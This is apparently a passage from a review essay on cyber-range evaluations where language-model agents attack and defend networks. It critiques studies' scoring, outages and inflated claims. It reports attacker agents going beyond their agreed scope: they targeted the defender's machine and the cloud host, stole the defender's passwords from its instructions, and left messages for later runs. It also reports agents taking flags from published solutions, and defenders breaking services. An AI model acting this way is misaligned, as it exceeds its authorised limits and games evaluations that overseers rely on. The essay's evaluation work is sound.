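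The open internet connection also undermined the success rates. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A success rate such as 6 out of 10 assumes that runs start from the same state and don't affect each other. Here the range was reset between runs, but what agents had left on the internet remained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar problem inside a target system, where one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already broken into.

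AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, control it in detail, and check that the intended route solves each task. It also plans to add monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. This will give its ranges a component that reacts to the attacker, although it will protect outsiders rather than the network under attack.

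## Dynamic Cyber Ranges: language models on both sides

AISI set up Zero Energy's defences in advance, and nobody responded while the models attacked. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added a second language model that tightens the hosts' security, reads the logs and tries to shut the attacker out during the attack. They call a range with such agents dynamic, although in Wang and colleagues' terms it is semi-dynamic, because only the attacker and the defender change the network.

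The researchers argue that fixed ranges stop being informative once models can solve them, while a defender built on the same models should improve along with the attacker. Alias Robotics, which employs the lead researchers, sells security agents and made both the scaffold used in the study and one of the two defender models. Another partner, CYBER RANGES, supplies commercial exercises. The researchers declare no competing interests.

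### What each side knows

The attacker in every defended test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received the address of an entry point and had to discover everything else. The defender received administrator credentials for the hosts it protected and, on the commercial ranges, a description of the network and access to the monitoring system. The defender therefore starts with more information than the attacker, whereas in Hammar and Stadler's stopping game the attacker sees everything and the defender sees only alerts. The defender still has to work out where the attacker is and which flaws it will use.

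On MHBench, the set of emulated networks on which Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo, the researchers tried three placements:

- one defender on a single host that lies on an important path
- one defender on every host, each working alone
- one defender with administrator access to all hosts

Each MHBench session lasted 60 minutes, and both sides worked at the same time. On the commercial ranges, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and the sessions had no fixed limit. The defender's MHBench instructions also included a warning that an attack would start soon, which a company's security team rarely knows.

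Each MHBench host holds a flag, a secret text that only an administrator can read, and the score is the number of flags the attacker collects. On the commercial ranges, the score is the number of hosts where the attacker gains administrator access.

### Six hosts and thirty hosts

The smaller MHBench network has two web servers and four databases. The attacker exploits a flaw in a web server and finds login keys there for the databases. The larger network has ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases, and one of the databases is the only way to reach the other nine.

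| Defender | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| On one web server | 4 | 18 |
| On the database that leads to the others | – | 20 |
| On one employee's computer | – | 20 or 21 |
| One on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One with access to all hosts | 0 | 0 |

The researchers ran each defence with Opus 4.6 and with alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model meant to run on a company's own computers. The attacker took the same number of flags against both models except on the employee's computer, where it took 21 against Opus 4.6 and 20 against alias2-mini.

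Guarding a single host achieved little because the attacker went around it. In the smaller network, it used the other web server, which had the same flaw. Speicher and colleagues' planning model predicts such detours. The attacker's four flags came from the databases, so it also missed the flag on the unguarded web server it had entered. It took its first flag after 53 minutes against Opus 4.6, so it may have run out of time.

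Placing a defender on the database that leads to the others had no effect because the attacker never got that far, even without one. Against a stronger attacker, the same placement might have protected up to ten flags.

Full coverage worked partly because the defenders finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag. One central defender did as well as 30 separate ones and cost $1.31 instead of $63 when both setups used Opus 4.6.

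### What the percentages count

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report defence success as the share of all flags that the attacker did not take. If the attacker takes $f$ of 30 flags, that is $1-f/30$. The formula gives a score of 33 per cent to a network with no defender, because the undefended attacker missed 10 flags. To measure what the defender contributed, the comparison should be with the 20 flags the attacker took without one:

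$$1-\frac{f}{20}.$$

| Defender, 30-host network | Reported success | Reduction from the undefended result |
|---|---|---|
| On one web server | 40% | 10% |
| On the database that leads to the others | 33% | 0% |
| On one employee's computer (Opus 4.6) | 30% | −5% |
| Full coverage | 100% | 100% |

The negative figure comes from one extra flag and is probably due to chance. The results table gives a single outcome per combination, and the researchers say the defenders' behaviour varies enough between runs to need statistical evaluation. A difference of one or two flags is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

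Two of the headline claims also need correcting. The introduction describes a fall in attacker success from 100 per cent to 0 on both networks, but on the larger one it fell from 67 per cent. The abstract states that defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent, where the upper figure comes from a commercial scenario in which the attacker took 6 hosts instead of 11. That range leaves out two worse results for the defenders. On the larger network with one guarded host, the attacker still took 60 to 70 per cent of the flags, and in another test on the commercial scenario the smaller defender saved no hosts.

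### The two commercial scenarios

Scenario A models a technology company with about 20 hosts. In 4 hours and 11 minutes without a defender, the attacker gained administrator access to 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered. It relied on default, reused and exposed passwords and exploited no software flaws. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it took six hosts in a session lasting 12 hours and 9 minutes and still gained control of the whole Active Directory domain.

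The defender had changed every password in the domain and blocked more than 6,000 login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, searched the logs and found the commands the defender had used to set the new passwords, including a domain administrator's. Most of the models described so far cannot represent this attack, because their state contains no logs and their attacker learns about the defender only through changes in the hosts.

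The researchers credit the defender with tripling the time to compromise and reducing the number of compromised hosts by 45 per cent. Both figures probably overstate its effect. An earlier undefended session also ended with only six compromised hosts, because some workstations crashed. In the defended session, the attacker copied the domain's password data after about four and a half hours, close to the length of the whole undefended attack.

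Scenario B models a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 hosts between them. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all of them. The Opus 4.6 defender used its head start to remove malware left by an earlier simulated intrusion and to tighten the firewalls. It noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked them 16 minutes later. The attacker had taken no hosts when the researchers stopped the session after almost seven hours. The first undefended session, in which the attacker took three hosts in just over four hours, is a fairer comparison than the full 48 hours.

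The smaller model also lost no hosts in Scenario B, but this was because strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already part of the scenario, kept the attacker out. The model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. A score of zero therefore does not show that the defender did anything useful.

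As the defender in Scenario A, alias2-mini spotted suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The abstract gives the speedup as tenfold, but these times make it about sixfold. However, alias2-mini did not change any domain passwords, and four hours in, it permanently locked itself out of its own machine by disabling password logins without first installing a login key. The attacker took 11 hosts, the same as with no defender. The researchers attribute this failure to instructions they had written for Opus 4.6, which is plausible but untested.

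They also acknowledge that the attacker was noisy. They had told it to work slowly and quietly, but its port scans and password guessing produced thousands of alerts. A quieter attacker would probably have been harder to detect.

### The missing cost of an outage

On the 30-host network, the defenders with full coverage set every host's firewall to refuse connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. They had been instructed to keep the services running, but the score counted only flags, so they still got a perfect result, as they would have by disconnecting the network. Such a range is also no more useful than an undefended one for comparing attackers, since every attacker scores zero when the servers are unreachable.

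Suppose instead that each host out of service for the session adds $c$ to the defender's loss, measured in flags. If the attacker takes $f$ flags and $u$ hosts are unreachable, the loss is

$$L=f+cu.$$

With no defender, the loss is 20. With full coverage, it is $30c$. With a defender on only one web server, the attacker took 18 flags and the defender locked itself out, making that host unreachable, so the loss is $18+c$. The best choice depends on $c$, which the experiment left out. Full coverage is best if $c$ is below 18/29, or about 0.62. Defending only the web server is best between 0.62 and 2, and having no defender is best above 2.

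The defenders also knew that an attack was coming. If an attack comes in only a fraction $q$ of sessions, defenders who do nothing lose $20q$ on average, while those who keep full coverage permanently still lose $30c$. With $q=0.01$, full coverage is better only if an outage counts for less than 1/150 of a flag.

When the defender is penalized for outages, the game is zero-sum only if the attacker gains from them. Such an attacker's best plan may be to make enough noise that the defender shuts the network down.

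Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested defenders under a cost of this kind. Their network had 37 virtual machines and simulated employees, and the attacker was an automated tool, not a language model. At each 30-second step the defender's cost is

$$\sum_{i\in\text{entered}}(C_i+I_i)+\sum_{j\in\text{shut down}}A_j,$$

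where $C$, $I$ and $A$ rate from 1 to 5 how much each host's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. Cutting a host off from other subnets, instead of shutting it down, costs half of $A$. For a host with $C=I=3$ and $A=4$, shutting it down pays if the defender believes with probability above 4/6 that the attacker would otherwise hold it.

The table shows average costs over two-hour attacks with simulated employees present. The direct attacker heads for the payroll server, and the exploring attacker chooses hosts more randomly.

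| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learning agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learning agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. The fixed rule cut the damage from the attack itself from 2,883 to 1,479, but the outages it caused added 8,046. A score that counted only the attacker's progress, like the one in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, would have made the rule look successful. Ordinary employees set off false alarms, and the defenders responded by shutting down uncompromised hosts. The human averages are rough because they come from five experienced people, three against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one. But the people did much better than the automated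 defenders, which Nyberg and colleagues attribute to better judgement about false alarms.

Some language-model defenders now face a penalty too. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the Cyberwheel simulator, the defender gains 15 points for blocking lateral movement and loses 10 for isolating an uncompromised host. If those were the only two outcomes, isolation would have a positive expected reward when the probability of blocking lateral movement was above 0.4. Unlike the penalty used by Nyberg and colleagues, this one applies only to unnecessary isolation and does not depend on the host's importance.

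### Contests that reward uptime

In attack-and-defence contests, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each attacks the other's machine while protecting its own. An outage lowers a team's score. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each in *Cybersecurity AI*, an earlier study from Alias Robotics and several universities. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. A team could earn 300 points by capturing its opponent's flags and 200 by keeping its own services running.

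Defenders fixed at least one flaw on 25 of the 46 machines (54 per cent), and attackers got into 13 (28 per cent). That difference is statistically significant, but the defenders' rate includes fixes that broke something. Defenders made a fix and kept their services fully available on only 11 machines (24 per cent). On 7 (15 per cent), they also kept the attacker out. Neither of these rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28 per cent.

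Balassone and colleagues conclude that neither side had a clear advantage, but 46 machines are too few to show that the sides were equal. The uncertainty range for the gap between 28 per cent for attack and 24 per cent for defence is from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The comparison is also lopsided, because a machine that nobody entered and nobody fixed counts as a failure for the defender. Attackers never got into 33 of the machines, yet only 7 count as complete defences.

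Under the availability rule, uptime decided 10 of the 11 wins. Balassone and colleagues attribute 3 wins to captured flags, but in two of those matches both teams had captured the same number of flags and uptime decided the winner. Another twelve matches were draws, most of them 200–200 with no flags taken. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as the remote login configuration, and lost points when this broke a service. People also stepped in to redirect agents, so the contests weren't fully autonomous.

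The same group's *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) uses a similar contest with ten machines and 20-minute matches. Services are checked every minute, and a team earns 13 points for each check it passes, so complete uptime is worth about 260 points, close to the 300 for both flags. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's model alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Services often degraded or went down during the matches.

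A later paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), computes Nash equilibria from an attack graph and gives the result to the agents as advice. Teams whose attacker and defender shared one graph won about 1.8 matches for each win by teams without the advice, and about 3.7 for each win by teams whose two agents received separate advice. This is some evidence, from only two exercises, that what an agent learns by attacking also helps it defend an identical machine.

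These contests used models from 2025 or early 2026 and lasted no more than 20 minutes, less time than the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* needed to capture its first flag. Newer models with more time could shift the results toward either attackers or defenders.

### Repairing the code between attacks

A defender can also remove the flaw itself, which need not interrupt the service. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this a turn-based game on a pharmacy's web application with ten known flaws. The attacker probes the application and reports each successful attack, including the faulty file and the cause. The defender uses the report to change the source code and restarts the application, and then a test checks whether the attack still works. Both agents use Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the game lasts up to five rounds. Unlike in self-play, the model is not trained. The agents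 start afresh in each round, and only the repaired application carries over.

Huang and colleagues separate real repairs from destructive ones. Let $F$ be the share of flaws for which the attack fails and $T$ the share for which the attack fails and the application still works. The share of destructive defences is then

$$D=F-T.$$

By round five, $T$ had reached 90 per cent and $D$ had stayed at zero. In a comparison system, where the agents cooperated instead of taking turns as opponents, $D$ reached 60 per cent, for example when the defending agent deleted critical files. For the 30-host network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, these measures would give full coverage, $F=100$ per cent, but $T=0$ if ordinary users were as unable to reach the servers as the attacker was.

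The attacker in this game behaves like a commissioned tester, giving its opponent a precise report that no real intruder would provide. Huang and colleagues credit these reports with keeping the repairs narrow. The game therefore models penetration testing as Hoffmann had in mind, to strengthen a system before an attack, better than it models an intrusion. The test was also small, with ten flaws in one application, so 90 per cent means nine repairs.

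Two of the paper's claims about the attacker are weaker. The number of successful attacks rose from five to seven, but this count is cumulative and cannot fall, so the rise does not show that the attacker improved. Huang and colleagues also argue that the attacker's uncertainty never increases from one round to the next, but this holds only on average. An attacker that is 90 per cent sure a route is open may become less certain after seeing something that lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. A repair can have this effect, as the information-decay model assumes.

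### Attackers that looked outside the network

When the defender blocked its targets, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sometimes went after the management network, the defender's own machine and the cloud platform that hosted the range. Its standing instructions already prohibited it from exceeding the agreed scope, but this was apparently too general, and the researchers had to name the systems that were off limits.

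In one session, both agents ran from a shared management machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions there, found the administrator passwords and used them to bypass the defences. The researchers then gave each agent a separate machine. Separate machines are a stronger remedy than a new rule in the instructions because they work even if the model ignores the rule.

On a training network of 15 machines from the company Hack The Box, the attacker, a team of Opus 4.6 agents, also looked up published solutions online. The team collected 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 as the result of real attacks. A single agent had also collected 14, so the team's apparent advantage came from the published solutions.

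This problem affects other tests that count flags. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 hacking challenges. Depending on the benchmark, only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags had a real exploit behind them in the logs. Not all the others involved cheating, since some agents worked out the flag by reasoning and others found it exposed. Counting only flags backed by an exploit lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 per cent and changed the models' ranking.
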